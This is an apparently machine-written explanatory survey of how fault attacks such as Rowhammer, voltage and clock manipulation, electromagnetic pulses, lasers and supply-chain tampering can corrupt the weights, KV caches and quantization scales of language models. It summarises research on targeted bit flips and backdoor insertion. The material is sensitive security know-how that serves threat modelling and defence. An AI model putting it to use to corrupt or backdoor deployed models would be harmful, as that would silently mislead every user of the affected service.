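# Where the hardware that runs large language models is exposed to fault attacks

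## What is a hardware fault, and where does a language model sit in the machine?

A large language model is a program that produces text by multiplying and adding billions of learned numbers, called weights. The weights are stored in a file. To run the model, a computer copies them into memory chips and feeds them through processors, usually graphics processors (GPUs). In a fault attack, the attacker makes a chip, memory or data link in this hardware produce wrong bits, and the model misbehaves even though its software and the file on disk are intact.

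A fault is a wrong value that hardware produces, either by accident or because someone caused it. The simplest kind is a bit flip, in which a stored or transmitted 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on keeping training runs going through hardware errors, lists what can happen when the wrong value reaches a program: the output may still be correct, the program may crash or hang, or it may continue and produce a wrong result that no mechanism reports. Engineers call this last outcome silent data corruption. It is hard to spot in a language model's output because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a correct one.

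Accidental faults are far older than language models. Particles from cosmic radiation can flip a bit in memory, and *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) adds voltage noise and the ageing of devices as causes. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey for newcomers, describes a voting system that counted 4,096 extra votes and attributes the error to a cosmic ray. A single flipped bit could explain the number, since 4,096 is 2¹², the value of one bit in a binary counter. Parts also wear out or leave the factory with defects that testing missed. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), such a part may miscalculate constantly, or only under certain workloads, temperatures or voltages.

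An attack can produce the same wrong bits as a random fault, but it is more likely to flip one that serves the attacker. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights holds 128 billion bits. A cosmic ray may hit any of them, while an attacker tries to choose the bit, or at least keeps going until a useful one flips. Studies of random flips are therefore a poor guide to the worst a deliberate flip can do, though they show well enough how a wrong value spreads.

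It also matters how long the wrong value lasts. A transient fault spoils one computation. A persistent fault stays until somebody reloads the data or resets the device. (Reliability engineers often use "transient" for the cause instead, so in their papers a particle strike is transient even when it leaves a wrong bit sitting in memory. A worn-out circuit is a harder case again, because the defect survives a reload.)

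Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured the difference by flipping bits in software. In each trial, they flipped one random bit in either an intermediate result or a stored weight, using three open models with roughly 4 to 8.5 billion parameters. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the models averaged 42.4% without faults. When the flip occurred during prompt processing, the average fell to 40.2% if it hit an intermediate result and 38.2% if it hit a weight. They attribute this modest gap to the wrong intermediate result entering only one pass through the model, while the wrong weight entered every later pass too.

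### From the disk to the arithmetic unit

A weight with the value 0.5 starts in a file on disk, where it may stay unchanged for months. When an operator starts the model, the computer reads the file into host memory, the main memory that serves the CPU. The weight then crosses PCIe, the link between the host and cards such as GPUs, into the GPU's own memory. It normally stays there for as long as the model runs.

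The GPU can fetch data from host memory directly, without the CPU copying each byte. This is called direct memory access (DMA). It is fast, but a device with unrestricted access to host memory could read or overwrite anything there, including the operating system. The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) sits between the devices and host memory, holds a table of the addresses each device may use, and blocks all other requests. It checks only addresses, so it does not stop a device from writing a wrong value to a permitted address.

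To compute with the weight, the GPU has to copy it again. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia design in which the arithmetic units sit in groups. Each group sends its requests through two levels of cache, which are small, fast memories on the GPU chip, to controllers that fetch data from the memory chips. The copied weight reaches a register beside an arithmetic unit, which uses it in a multiplication. Other data then overwrite the copy. The GPU repeats this for each new token (a word or piece of a word) because the weights take up gigabytes and don't fit in the caches, which hold megabytes.

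The same flip can thus last for a microsecond or for weeks:

- In a register or an arithmetic unit, it spoils one calculation.
- In a cache, it lasts until other data take its place.
- On the PCIe link the disturbance is over in an instant, but if the link's own checks miss it, the wrong value settles in GPU memory.
- In GPU memory, every computation that uses the weight uses the wrong one until somebody loads the model again.

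Reloading normally fixes the last two. But operating systems keep recently read files in host memory, and if the flip is in that copy, reloading brings the flip back.

The path is often shorter on phones and small AI computers because the CPU and GPU share one memory, so the weight never crosses PCIe.

### Other data that a fault can hit

Weights share GPU memory with several other kinds of data, including activations, which are the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. The GPU computes new activations for every token, so a wrong one disappears quickly unless it has changed the chosen token or data stored for later use.

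The model keeps a key-value (KV) cache. While processing a prompt, the GPU computes a set of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and stores them so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every later token. Each new token adds entries to the cache without changing the old ones.

Some cache entries outlive a conversation. Many requests to a service open with the same instructions, and vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, computes the cache blocks for that opening once and reuses them. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, note that vLLM reads finished blocks and never overwrites them, so a popular block can stay in memory indefinitely. They used software to flip bits in such blocks, followed 24,000 later requests across two models, and found that the damage did not fade. Yamamoto and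 Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, explain that the damage also reaches other users, because every request with that opening reads the same physical copy.

To save memory, many operators store weights as 8-bit or 4-bit whole numbers. The program recovers an approximate weight by multiplying the whole number by a step size, called the quantization scale. *BitHydra* (2025) describes the 8-bit case with one scale for each layer; other schemes use one for each small block of weights. Because many weights share a scale, a bit flip in the scale changes all of them, rather than the single weight affected by a flip in a stored whole number.

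A page table translates the virtual addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory and keeps each program within its own share. It contains no part of the model, but a flipped bit in one of its entries can redirect a program to memory that belongs to someone else. This breaches access control, even if the model's numbers don't change.

How often the system rewrites each kind of data sets the limit on how long a flip can last:

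| Data | When the system writes it | How long a wrong bit can last |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and quantization scales | Once, at loading | Until a reload from a good copy |
| Activations | Anew for every token | One computation, unless the effect reaches the output or the KV cache |
| KV cache of one conversation | Once for each token | Until the software discards the conversation's cache |
| Shared KV-cache block | Once | Until the serving software evicts the block |
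| Page-table entry | When the system assigns, moves or frees memory | Until the system rewrites the entry |

### Memory chips

Host memory and GPU memory both consist of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor, and a transistor controls access to it. The cells are arranged in grids of rows and columns, and several grids make up a bank. To reach any cell, the chip opens the whole row that contains it. As *Autoformalizing Memory Specifications with Agents* (2026) explains, opening a cell to read it drains part of its charge, so amplifiers beside the grid detect the small voltage difference and immediately restore the cell to a full 0 or 1.

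Charge also leaks away when nothing reads the cell, so the memory controller has every row refreshed regularly. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) gives the typical refresh interval as 64 milliseconds for DDR4 and 32 for DDR5. It is also 32 milliseconds for the GDDR6 on the GPUs that Lin and colleagues studied. Refreshing prevents flips but does not repair them, because it restores whatever value the amplifiers detect. If a cell has lost so much charge that a 1 looks like a 0, the refresh writes a full 0, and later refreshes preserve the error. Rowhammer, which flips bits in one row by activating neighbouring rows very often, therefore has to flip them between two refreshes of that row.

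*HammerSim* (2026) names DDR, GDDR and LPDDR as families of DRAM. Desktop and server CPUs use DDR, so host memory is usually DDR. LPDDR is the low-power variant for phones, thin laptops and edge devices, which are small computers that run a model locally instead of in a data centre. Graphics and workstation cards use GDDR, placed around the processor. Large data-centre GPUs use a fourth family, HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which stacks memory chips and places the stack next to the GPU in the same package.

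Stacked memory seems to be less reliable. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) compares two studies of large fleets, in which DDR4 in ByteDance's servers averaged 0.07 errors per device per month and HBM2, which is stacked, averaged 35 in Huawei's accelerators. The paper acknowledges that platforms and workloads differed, so the factor of 500 is rough. The comparison also covers only accidental errors, and memory that often fails by itself is not necessarily the easiest for an attacker to disturb.

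### Error-correcting codes

The standard protection for stored bits is an error-correcting code (ECC). The hardware stores a few check bits with each block of data and uses them to test the block when reading it. The most common variety is SECDED, short for single-error correction, double-error detection.

Four data bits are enough to show the principle. Suppose A, B, C and D are 1, 0, 1 and 1. Three check bits each cover a group of three data bits, and each makes the number of 1s even in its group, counting the check bit itself. The first covers A, B and D, the second covers A, C and D, and the third covers B, C and D. A fourth check bit makes the number of 1s across all eight bits even.

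- **One flip.** If C flips, the second and third groups fail, the first still holds, and the total turns odd. Only C belongs to the second and third groups and not to the first, so the hardware flips it back.
- **Two flips.** If A and C both flip, the first and third groups fail but the total stays even. Two bits must be wrong, and the checks cannot tell which two. This is a detected uncorrectable error.
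- **Three flips.** If A, B and C flip, the errors cancel within every group and only the total is odd. That pattern looks exactly like a flip in the fourth check bit, so the hardware "repairs" the check bit and delivers three wrong data bits as good ones.

Real codes cover larger blocks. DDR4 server memory typically adds 8 check bits to 64 data bits. Lin and colleagues cite earlier analysis suggesting that workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory use one byte of code for every 16 bytes of data. When a single bit flips, those GPUs correct it and only increment a counter. When Nvidia's Ampere GPUs detect an error they can't correct, they abort all running work and need a reset, so the model goes offline for a while even though the error was caught.

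Newer memories such as DDR5 and HBM3 also correct some errors inside the memory chip, but this helps only with errors that arise there. Ko and colleagues note that faults in the input and output circuits, or in the vertical connections of an HBM stack, can still cause errors that escape this correction. ECC also misses computing errors, because if an arithmetic unit produces a wrong result, the memory stores it with valid check bits.

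SECDED works well as long as flips are rare and independent of one another, as those caused by stray particles mostly are. An attacker may be able to violate that condition. Lin and colleagues, for example, caused double and triple flips on a GPU with ECC switched on.

### How much one bit matters

The damage from a flip depends on which bit it hits and on how the machine encodes the number. Two 16-bit floating-point formats are common for language models. BF16 has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits; FP16 has 1, 5 and 10. The mantissa holds the digits and the exponent holds the scale. For ordinary values in BF16,

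value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.mantissa

and FP16 works the same way with 15 in place of 127.

The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so BF16 stores the exponent 126, in binary 01111110. Flipping the top bit gives 11111110, which is 254, and the value becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. FP16 stores the exponent 14, or 01110. The same flip gives 11110, which is 30, and the value becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flips elsewhere in the number do much less:

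| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result in BF16 | Result in FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.5039 | 0.5005 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 32,768 |

The effect of a flip also depends on whether the bit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The top exponent bit is 0 in any value with magnitude below 2, so flipping it makes the value larger. Typical weights are well below 2. In larger values that bit is 1, and flipping it shrinks the value towards zero.

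An 8-bit integer (INT8) has no exponent. It ranges from −128 to 127, and *TFL* (2026) observes that no bit flip can take it outside that range. Flipping the top bit changes the value by 128, so 5 becomes −123. With a scale of 0.01, the weight goes from 0.05 to −1.23, which is a large error but far smaller than 10³⁸.

Experiments broadly agree with the arithmetic. Phi-3.5-mini, one of the models Huang and colleagues tested, answered yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ set with 84.0% accuracy when intact. Flips in the top exponent bit of its FP16 activations lowered accuracy to 62.8%, while flips in any other position left it above 80%. Huang and colleagues also found that quantized integers tolerated faults best, followed by FP16, FP32 (the 32-bit format) and BF16. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) likewise reports that, with 500 faults injected for each tested position,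 the lowest bits were almost harmless and the top two of 32 were the most sensitive.

A small numerical error can still change an answer. In the shared KV-cache blocks that Yamamoto and Matsuura tested, flips in the top exponent bit caused about 72% of the cases where the output became gibberish, and flips in mantissa or sign bits caused none. Yet flips in 13 of the 16 bit positions produced readable text that differed from the original, and a reader without the original could not have noticed the change. Integer weights are also vulnerable through their scale, which programs usually store as a floating-point number. A flip in the scale's top exponent bit multiplies every weight that uses that scale by the same enormous factor.

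## How are faults caused, and what access does each method need?

Some fault attacks need only permission to run a program, which anyone can get by renting a machine from a cloud provider. Others need an administrator's rights, a malicious device in a PCIe slot, or the chip itself on a workbench. Who can carry out an attack depends largely on the access it needs, so the methods below are ordered from those that need only ordinary code to those that need physical access to the hardware.

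### Rowhammer: ordinary code on a shared machine

A Rowhammer program changes bits in memory it is not allowed to access, using only reads of its own memory. *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016) summarises the 2014 experiments that exposed this effect in ordinary memory chips.

Each DRAM row has a wordline, a wire that opens all the cells in the row when its voltage rises. *RowHammer* (2019), a retrospective on the discovery, explains that changing the voltage on one wordline can disturb the one beside it, so that the transistors in the neighbouring row open slightly for a moment and a little charge escapes each time. If a program opens a row many thousands of times before the next refresh, some cells in the neighbouring row lose so much charge that the chip reads the wrong value. The researchers couldn't examine the chips' internal structure, so the retrospective treats this coupling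 between wordlines as one of three likely causes. At least two manufacturers confirmed that all three are possible.

Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers and found flips in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. The flips differed from those of a cosmic ray in ways that matter to an attacker:

- They appeared in the rows directly beside the hammered one.
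- They were repeatable. More than 70% of the cells that flipped did so in all ten runs of the test.
- Each cell flipped in one direction only. Some cells represent a 1 by holding charge and others by lacking it, and hammering only removes charge.

How vulnerable a computer is depends on the rest of the machine as well as the memory module. When Kim and colleagues ran their program on a 2 GB module, they counted about 22,900 bit flips with one Intel processor and 59 with an AMD one.

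In these tests, the flips disappeared when the refresh interval fell from 64 milliseconds to 8, but refreshing eight times as often uses more power and slows the memory down. Simple ECC did not catch every flip, because up to four occurred in a single cache line, the small block that a processor fetches at once.

### Why Target Row Refresh falls short

Memory manufacturers responded with Target Row Refresh (TRR), in which the chip detects rows that are opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. A counter for each of the chip's many rows would take up space, so typical designs track only a few. When more rows are busy than the tracker can hold, it misses some of them, and their neighbours get no extra refresh.

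The trackers can be very small. *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (2021) reports that one manufacturer's design tracked only one row at a time, and that most versions shared that one slot across all the chip's banks.

In *TRRespass*, Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues (2020) tested this protection on 42 recent DDR4 modules, most of which carried a manufacturer's setting that marked them as free of Rowhammer. None of the Rowhammer methods known at the time flipped a bit in any of them. Methods that took the tracker's limits into account flipped bits in 13 of the modules and in 5 of 13 phones. The other 29 modules may be safe, or the search may have missed a method that works on them.

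With the protection switched off, Frigo and colleagues needed as few as 45,000 row openings to flip a bit, compared with about 139,000 on older DDR3 memory. The newer cells were easier to disturb, so the memory relied more on this protection, which was incomplete.

*GPUHammer* (2025), which extended Rowhammer to a GPU's memory, cites an attack that still worked on some chips of the newer DDR5 type. *PVAC* (2026) describes target row refresh (TRR), a defense against Rowhammer, as vulnerable to carefully designed access patterns, and notes that the DDR5 standard adds another mechanism called refresh management.

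Kim and colleagues proposed a defence that doesn't need to track which rows have been opened. Each time a row closes, the defence refreshes a neighbouring row with a low probability. A row opened thousands of times would almost certainly trigger a refresh of its neighbours. The researchers estimated an average slowdown of 0.2%.

### How a stranger's code reaches the same machine

Cloud providers divide large servers into virtual machines and rent them to different customers. A program called the hypervisor gives each virtual machine its own share of physical memory and blocks access to the rest, but this doesn't prevent electrical disturbance between adjacent rows of memory. If one customer's row lies beside another's, the first customer may be able to flip the second one's bits. Kim and colleagues warned that isolation between virtual machines could fail in this way.

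Customers can also share a GPU. With time-sharing, the GPU runs one program for a short period and then switches to another. Both programs' data can stay in GPU memory throughout, so one program may run while the other's weights remain in the same memory chips.

Someone who only chats with a model is not a co-tenant in this sense, because they send text and the operator's software decides which memory the machine reads. They can become one if the service also runs code that a user or the model wrote on the same server as the weights, even if a sandbox blocks that code from accessing any files. On a laptop running a local model, a web page might give an attacker enough access, since researchers have carried out Rowhammer from JavaScript.

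Single-tenant hosting gives one customer the whole physical machine, so no other customer's code runs on it. Malware and the customer's own untrusted programs can still run, and the provider's administrators keep whatever control they had over the hardware.

### Administrator control of voltage and clock

Processors constantly adjust their voltage and clock frequency to save energy. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to the frequency and to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10% cuts that power by 19%. Many chips let system software make these adjustments, and an attacker with administrator rights may be able to set a voltage or frequency at which the chip makes errors.

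A processor works in steps set by its clock. During one step, a signal leaves a register, passes through a chain of logic gates and must settle at the next register before the clock ticks again. Leaving aside small differences in when the tick reaches each register, Liu and colleagues give the condition as

clock period > register delay + slowest path through the gates + settling time

Suppose the clock period is 1 nanosecond, the register delay and settling time are 0.1 each, and the slowest path takes 0.7. The total is 0.9, so the signal arrives in time. Lower voltage makes gates switch more slowly. If the path then takes 0.84 nanoseconds, the total is 1.04, and the register may capture the wrong value. A faster clock causes the same problem by shortening the period.

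*Faults That Fortify* (2026), a study of GPUs at reduced voltage, approximates the probability of a fault as

P ≈ e^(−β(V − V_min))

where V is the supply voltage, V_min is the lowest safe voltage and β sets how steeply the risk rises. Because the relation is exponential, a chip can tolerate most of a voltage reduction and then start to fail over a narrow range. If the voltage falls too far, the machine crashes, so an attacker has to stay within that range.

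Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017), in *CLKSCREW*, showed that attackers could use such software controls to cause faults. They overclocked the ARM processor of a Nexus 6 phone and extracted secret keys from TrustZone, a protected area that even the phone's operating system is not supposed to read. Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, in *Plundervolt*, used voltage to cause faults in Intel's SGX, which creates protected areas called enclaves, and reported the attack to Intel in June 2019. SGX encrypts and checks enclave data in memory, but the faults occurred inside the processor, so the results were already wrong before SGX encrypted them.

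Both attacks need administrator-level control. On an ordinary server, a person with that control could edit the model's weights directly, without causing faults. The attacks matter where hardware is supposed to protect a model from the machine's own administrator, as in some confidential cloud services. Murdock and colleagues also looked at whether one virtual machine could attack another by lowering the processor's voltage. The hypervisor would have to give its guests direct access to the voltage control, and the researchers found no real configuration that did. The one Xeon server processor they tried did not respond to the control.

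Tests on a CPU made integer multiplications fail but not simple additions, probably because a multiplication passes through a longer chain of gates. Language models multiply constantly, but most large models run on GPUs, which these tests did not cover.

In *Lightning* (2021), Qiu, Sun and colleagues caused faults on three consumer Nvidia GPUs while these ran image classifiers. In their scenario, the cloud's hypervisor cannot read a customer's memory but still controls the GPU driver, which manages power. They note that a voltage and a frequency can each be within the permitted range and still cause faults together, so a driver that only checks the two limits separately would miss the problem. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, reports that some vendors have since disabled every software interface to the voltage and frequency controls.

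### Devices and networks that reach host memory

The IOMMU is meant to stop a malicious device from overwriting the weights through DMA, but Rowhammer could get around it. A device can access rows within its permitted region so often that bits flip in the rows just outside, and every request still passes the IOMMU's check.

In *Thunderhammer* (2025), Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues flipped bits in host memory from devices in a PCIe slot and on a Thunderbolt port. An attacker can use the Thunderbolt port, which often has the same socket as USB-C, without opening the case. A commercially available board was enough for DDR3 memory, but it failed as sold on a DDR4 module with TRR, and the researchers had to build a custom device with precise timing. They switched off the computer's virtualisation features for their initial tests, and they describe escape from the IOMMU's restrictions as possible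 in principle. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that a device can cause flips than that it can take over a well-configured server.

Network traffic can sometimes cause faults. Dumitru and colleagues describe an earlier attack called Throwhammer, which used remote direct memory access (RDMA). RDMA lets one computer read or write part of another's memory over a network without involving the other computer's CPU. Another attack, Nethammer, depended on the target's network software bypassing or emptying its caches as packets arrived. Clusters for large models commonly use RDMA, so they have this kind of access, but these experiments did not target language models and mostly used older memory.

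### Physical proximity

Intel's fix for Plundervolt restricts software control of the voltage. However, a separate chip on the motherboard supplies that voltage, and someone who opens the case can interfere with the chip directly. Intel does not intend SGX to withstand such tampering.

In a **supply or clock glitch**, the attacker briefly changes the voltage or clock signal entering the chip. As in the software attacks, this makes signals miss their clock edge. Glitches are cheap but affect the whole chip, so the attacker controls when the fault happens much better than where. They work on finished products. Liu and colleagues list a smart meter, a Starlink terminal and the Nintendo Switch among the devices attacked this way.

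**Electromagnetic pulses.** A coil close to the chip produces a short magnetic pulse, which induces voltages in the chip's many loops of wire. The resulting currents disturb the local power supply, so gates slow down and signals arrive late. The currents can also upset a register as it captures a value, and experiments suggest that both effects can occur in the same attack. The pulse acts on one area of the chip, though not on a single transistor. The attacker usually doesn't need to open the chip's package.

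**Lasers.** Laser light releases charge in the silicon it reaches, and the resulting current can switch a circuit to the wrong state. A well-focused laser can change a single bit. Liu and colleagues cite successful single-bit faults on 45-nanometre chips, with some limitations. Current GPUs have much smaller transistors, which makes it harder to hit just one. The attacker has to open the package and expose the silicon.

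Liu and colleagues quote success rates of 1.4% for glitches, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and nearly 100% for lasers. These figures come from separate experiments on different devices, so they are a rough guide at best. A low rate may not protect a device, because an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts a minute needs only about a minute on average to succeed with an attack that works once in 1,000 attempts.

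A locked data centre makes all of this difficult for an outsider. Edge devices are more exposed because an attacker may own the device, or can take it away and work on it undisturbed. With that access, an attacker could also fit an interposer, a small circuit placed between two components that alters the signals passing through it.

### Tampering before delivery

Someone at a factory, distributor or repair shop can alter hardware before the operator receives it, so guards and login rules at the data centre cannot prevent the alteration.

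There is little public evidence of fault attacks prepared by a hardware manufacturer or supplier. Dumitru and colleagues say that a manufacturer could build their hammering function into a regular device alongside its normal function. Such a device could pass an ordinary test and attack later. Their own device was research equipment, and they did not hide it in a commercial product. Memory modules might also carry a risk, since a supplier could test which cells flip before shipping the modules. Kim and colleagues found that most flips repeat, which suggests the test results would remain useful, but that is an inference and not a demonstrated attack.

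### From some bit to the right bit

An attacker may be able to run code near a model but not flip any bits, or flip some bits but not useful ones. Papers on language models often don't distinguish between these three abilities.

Renting a virtual machine on the right server provides only the first. Whether any bit flips then depends on the memory and its defences. To flip a chosen bit, the attacker also needs that bit to be in a cell that can flip in the required direction. In the worst module that Kim and colleagues measured, about one cell in 1,700 flipped. A bit in a random cell of that module has roughly half that chance of being in one that flips in the right direction. In the worst module from the least affected manufacturer, about one cell in 53,000 flipped. Attackers can try to influence where the computer places the victim's data, but Liu and colleagues list this as one of Rowhammer's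 main difficulties.

In GPU experiments by Qiu and colleagues, random voltage faults reduced the accuracy of four image classifiers by only 1.9% to 6.8%. Faults aimed at sensitive parts of the computation reduced accuracy by 64.5% on average.

In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who knows the whole model and can use Rowhammer to make precise bit flips on an edge device. They support the Rowhammer assumption by citing earlier work on other systems. In their own experiments, they simulated the flips on a server with five Nvidia A100 GPUs. The results show how much harm about 50 well-chosen flips could do, but not whether an attacker could produce those flips on an edge device.

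### Does the attacker know the weights?

An attacker who wants to target specific bits must first work out which bits matter, usually by searching a private copy of the model. In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare four earlier attacks on language models, including *SilentStriker*, and find that all four require the victim's weights and sample data. Security researchers call this requirement a white-box assumption.

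It is reasonable to assume that an attacker knows the weights of an open-weight model, since anyone can download them. But the attacker needs the same version the target runs, because fine-tuning changes the weights and a 4-bit copy stores different bits from a 16-bit copy. The attacker must also find out where the weights are in physical memory, which the downloaded file doesn't reveal.

The assumption that an attacker has the weights is doubtful for closed models, whose developers keep them secret. An attacker who had the weights would probably have already broken into the developer's systems.

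Almalky and colleagues propose an attack that requires less access. The attacker knows only the architecture, meaning the arrangement and size of the model's layers, and searches a public model with the same design for vulnerable positions. They tested six open models and report that the same positions remained vulnerable across different tasks and after fine-tuning. This is useful evidence about private versions of open models, which inherit most of their weights from the public original, but weaker evidence about a closed model that a company trained from scratch. Almalky and colleagues argue that companies usually publish the architecture, but developers of leading closed models often withhold details as basic as the number of layers.

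Some attackers don't need to know the weights. A random fault may be enough to crash a service, and an attack on a page table doesn't involve the weights.

### The methods compared

The prices below are equipment estimates from Liu and colleagues' survey, mostly for attacks on small chips. Attacks on a large data-centre GPU could cost more. The cost also depends heavily on the fault required. The survey lists a $10 electromagnetic tool that makes a simple processor skip an instruction, and a laser setup of about $100,000 that flips single bits.

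| Method | Access needed | Precision | How long the fault lasts | Equipment cost | Typical victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer | Ordinary code on the same machine | Single bits, but only in vulnerable cells | Until the system rewrites or reloads the data | None beyond computer time | Shared servers, laptops, phones |
| Voltage or clock control by software | Administrator or driver control | Good timing, little control over the bit | One computation, unless the machine stores the result | None | Protected enclaves, GPUs under an untrusted operator |
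| Rowhammer from a device or network | Control of a connected device, or suitable network access | As for Rowhammer | As for Rowhammer | A programmable card, or none for network attacks | Host memory |
| Supply or clock glitch | Contact with the board | Whole chip at a chosen moment | Usually one computation | $50–600 | Embedded and edge devices |
| Electromagnetic pulse | A coil close to the chip | A small area of the chip | One computation, or until the system overwrites a stored value | $4,000 to over $10,000 | Embedded and edge devices |
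| Laser | Exposed silicon | Down to one bit on older chips | One computation, or until the system overwrites a stored value | $500 to over $50,000 | Security chips, microcontrollers |
| Tampering before delivery | A place in the supply chain | Depends on the alteration | Possible for as long as the part stays installed | Varies | Any machine that receives the part |

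## Can weights be altered in the host computer's memory?

Researchers have flipped bits in DDR3, DDR4 and DDR5 memory, including server memory with ECC, and have used such flips to change how image classifiers behave. There is much less evidence for language models. One study reports altering a language model with a hardware bit flip, but some of its figures are hard to reconcile with how Rowhammer works.

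### How a model file sits in host memory

Many people run language models on computers that have no GPU, or one with too little memory for the whole model. They often use .gguf files, which contain a short header, metadata describing the model, and the weights, usually quantized. llama.cpp, the open-source program behind the format, can run a model from such a file on a laptop's CPU. The weights then stay in host memory for as long as the model runs.

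By default, llama.cpp maps the file into memory. The operating system assigns part of the program's virtual address range to the file and reads each piece from disk when the program first accesses it. These pieces, called pages, typically hold 4,096 bytes, enough for more than 7,000 weights in a common 4-bit format. The operating system keeps them in the page cache, an area of memory for recently read files.

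Programs that map the same weights file share the same physical pages. This saves a lot of memory, but a single bit flip then changes the model for all of them. Any program with permission to read the file can map it, including one the operator has no reason to trust. The page table marks the pages as read-only, but that doesn't stop Rowhammer. Virtual machines normally have separate page caches, so two cloud customers would not usually share these pages.

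A Rowhammer flip in a mapped file can last a long time because the operating system doesn't register it as a change. When a program writes to a page, the processor marks the page as changed, and the operating system may later save it to disk. A flip isn't a write, so the page stays marked as unchanged. The operating system therefore never saves the wrong bit to disk, but nothing prompts it to read the page again either, because it treats an unchanged page as identical to the file.

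The model program only reads the weights, so the wrong bit stays until the operating system discards the page to free memory or the computer restarts. Restarting only the program may not fix the error, because it can get the same cached page.

Other programs copy the weights into private memory. A flip in a private copy affects only that program and disappears when the program closes.

### CPU memory from DDR4 to DDR5

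Blacksmith, a Rowhammer program from 2022, searched automatically for gaps in each module's TRR and so did considerably better on DDR4 than Frigo and colleagues had. Its developers flipped bits in all 40 DDR4 modules they tested. Lin and colleagues cite a maximum of 550,000 flips per gigabyte for Blacksmith, or roughly one bit in 15,000.

Servers usually have ECC memory, which corrects isolated flips. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes using Rowhammer to flip bits in RSA public keys, the numbers a server uses to check digital signatures. The server then accepted messages that nobody had signed with the original key. The paper presents its technique as the first complete Rowhammer technique to work on servers with DDR4 ECC memory, specifically Intel servers with Hynix memory.

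The target was a key rather than a model, but software loads both once and then only reads them. A particular weight may be harder to change, though, because an attacker generally needs several flips in the same protected block to get past ECC, which leaves less choice about which bits change.

DDR5 has stronger protection than DDR4. In *Phoenix* (unrelated to the training paper of the same name), Meyer, Jattke and colleagues (2026) worked out how TRR operates in DDR5 chips. They found far fewer blind spots than in DDR4, spread over many refresh intervals, so an attack has to precisely track thousands of refreshes. The chips provided this protection without using the refresh management commands that the DDR5 standard offers.

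The Hacker News' *Phoenix RowHammer Attack Bypasses Advanced DDR5 Memory Protections in 109 Seconds* (2025) reports that researchers can reliably flip bits in DDR5 memory from SK Hynix and that the error correction inside the chips doesn't stop the attack. Nobody can update memory chips already in use, so the researchers expect them to remain vulnerable for years. They recommend refreshing the memory three times as often, which they found stopped the flips on their test systems.

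### How many ordinary computers are vulnerable?

In laboratory tests, researchers choose the memory and adjust their tools to it. In *FLIPPYRAM*, Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) instead tested computers in everyday use. They combined seven Rowhammer tools into one automatic program and handed out thousands of USB sticks containing it, mainly at conferences and universities. Between December 2024 and June 2025, they received results from 1,006 test runs on 822 computers. Bits flipped in 126 runs (12.5%) and on 93 computers (11.3%).

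| Memory | Test runs | Runs with flips |
|---|---|---|
| DDR3 | 302 | 82 (27.2%) |
| DDR4 | 502 | 44 (8.8%) |
| DDR5 | 83 | 0 |
| LPDDR3, LPDDR4 and LPDDR5 | 84 | 0 |
| DDR2 or unidentified | 35 | 0 |

The study found no bit flips in DDR5 memory, but this result means very little because the study did not include the one tool then known to flip bits in DDR5. That tool was also the first to work well with AMD processors, so its absence may explain why the study found flips in only 3 of 224 runs on AMD machines, compared with 123 of 777 on Intel machines.

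The DDR4 figure is probably too low as well. Most of the tools first have to work out how the processor distributes addresses across the memory chips, and the program succeeded at this in only 453 of the 1,006 runs. Many of the negative results may therefore be due to tools that failed to start rather than to resistant memory.

Longer tests also found more machines to be vulnerable. Bit flips appeared in 4.7% of three-hour runs, 10.6% of eight-hour runs and 30.7% of sixty-hour runs. Some of that increase may come from differences in hardware, since Heckel and colleagues used the sixty-hour setting for the computer rooms at their own institution. On one computer, a tool ran for more than ten hours before the first flip.

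The share of affected modules varied widely by manufacturer. Heckel and colleagues counted 31.7% of Samsung modules and 28.6% of Hynix modules as affected, but only 2.4% of Micron modules. Micron's TRR may be better, or the existing tools may happen to work better on the other manufacturers' designs.

Heckel and colleagues think 12.5% is a low estimate of the share of machines whose memory bits can be flipped, and that better techniques could raise it to between 20% and 40%. Fewer machines may be open to a practical attack. The test system switched on a memory setting that an ordinary program usually can't obtain without administrator rights, and every tool that worked well on DDR4 needed it. The test also counted any flip as a success, wherever it occurred. Blacksmith found 82,515 flips in 40 runs, or about 2,000 per run, which is far below its laboratory maximum.

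The participants were mostly security researchers, students and other technically minded people testing computers they had at hand. People run .gguf models on machines like these, so the results are more relevant to local models than to cloud servers.

### Backdoors in image classifiers

An attacker who wants to change a model's behaviour without making it obviously worse can add a backdoor. The model then works normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger, which makes it give the answer the attacker wants.

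In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021), Tol, Islam and colleagues report the first backdoor inserted into a classifier with real Rowhammer flips. They found that earlier studies, which changed the bits in software, often assumed flips that the hardware couldn't deliver.

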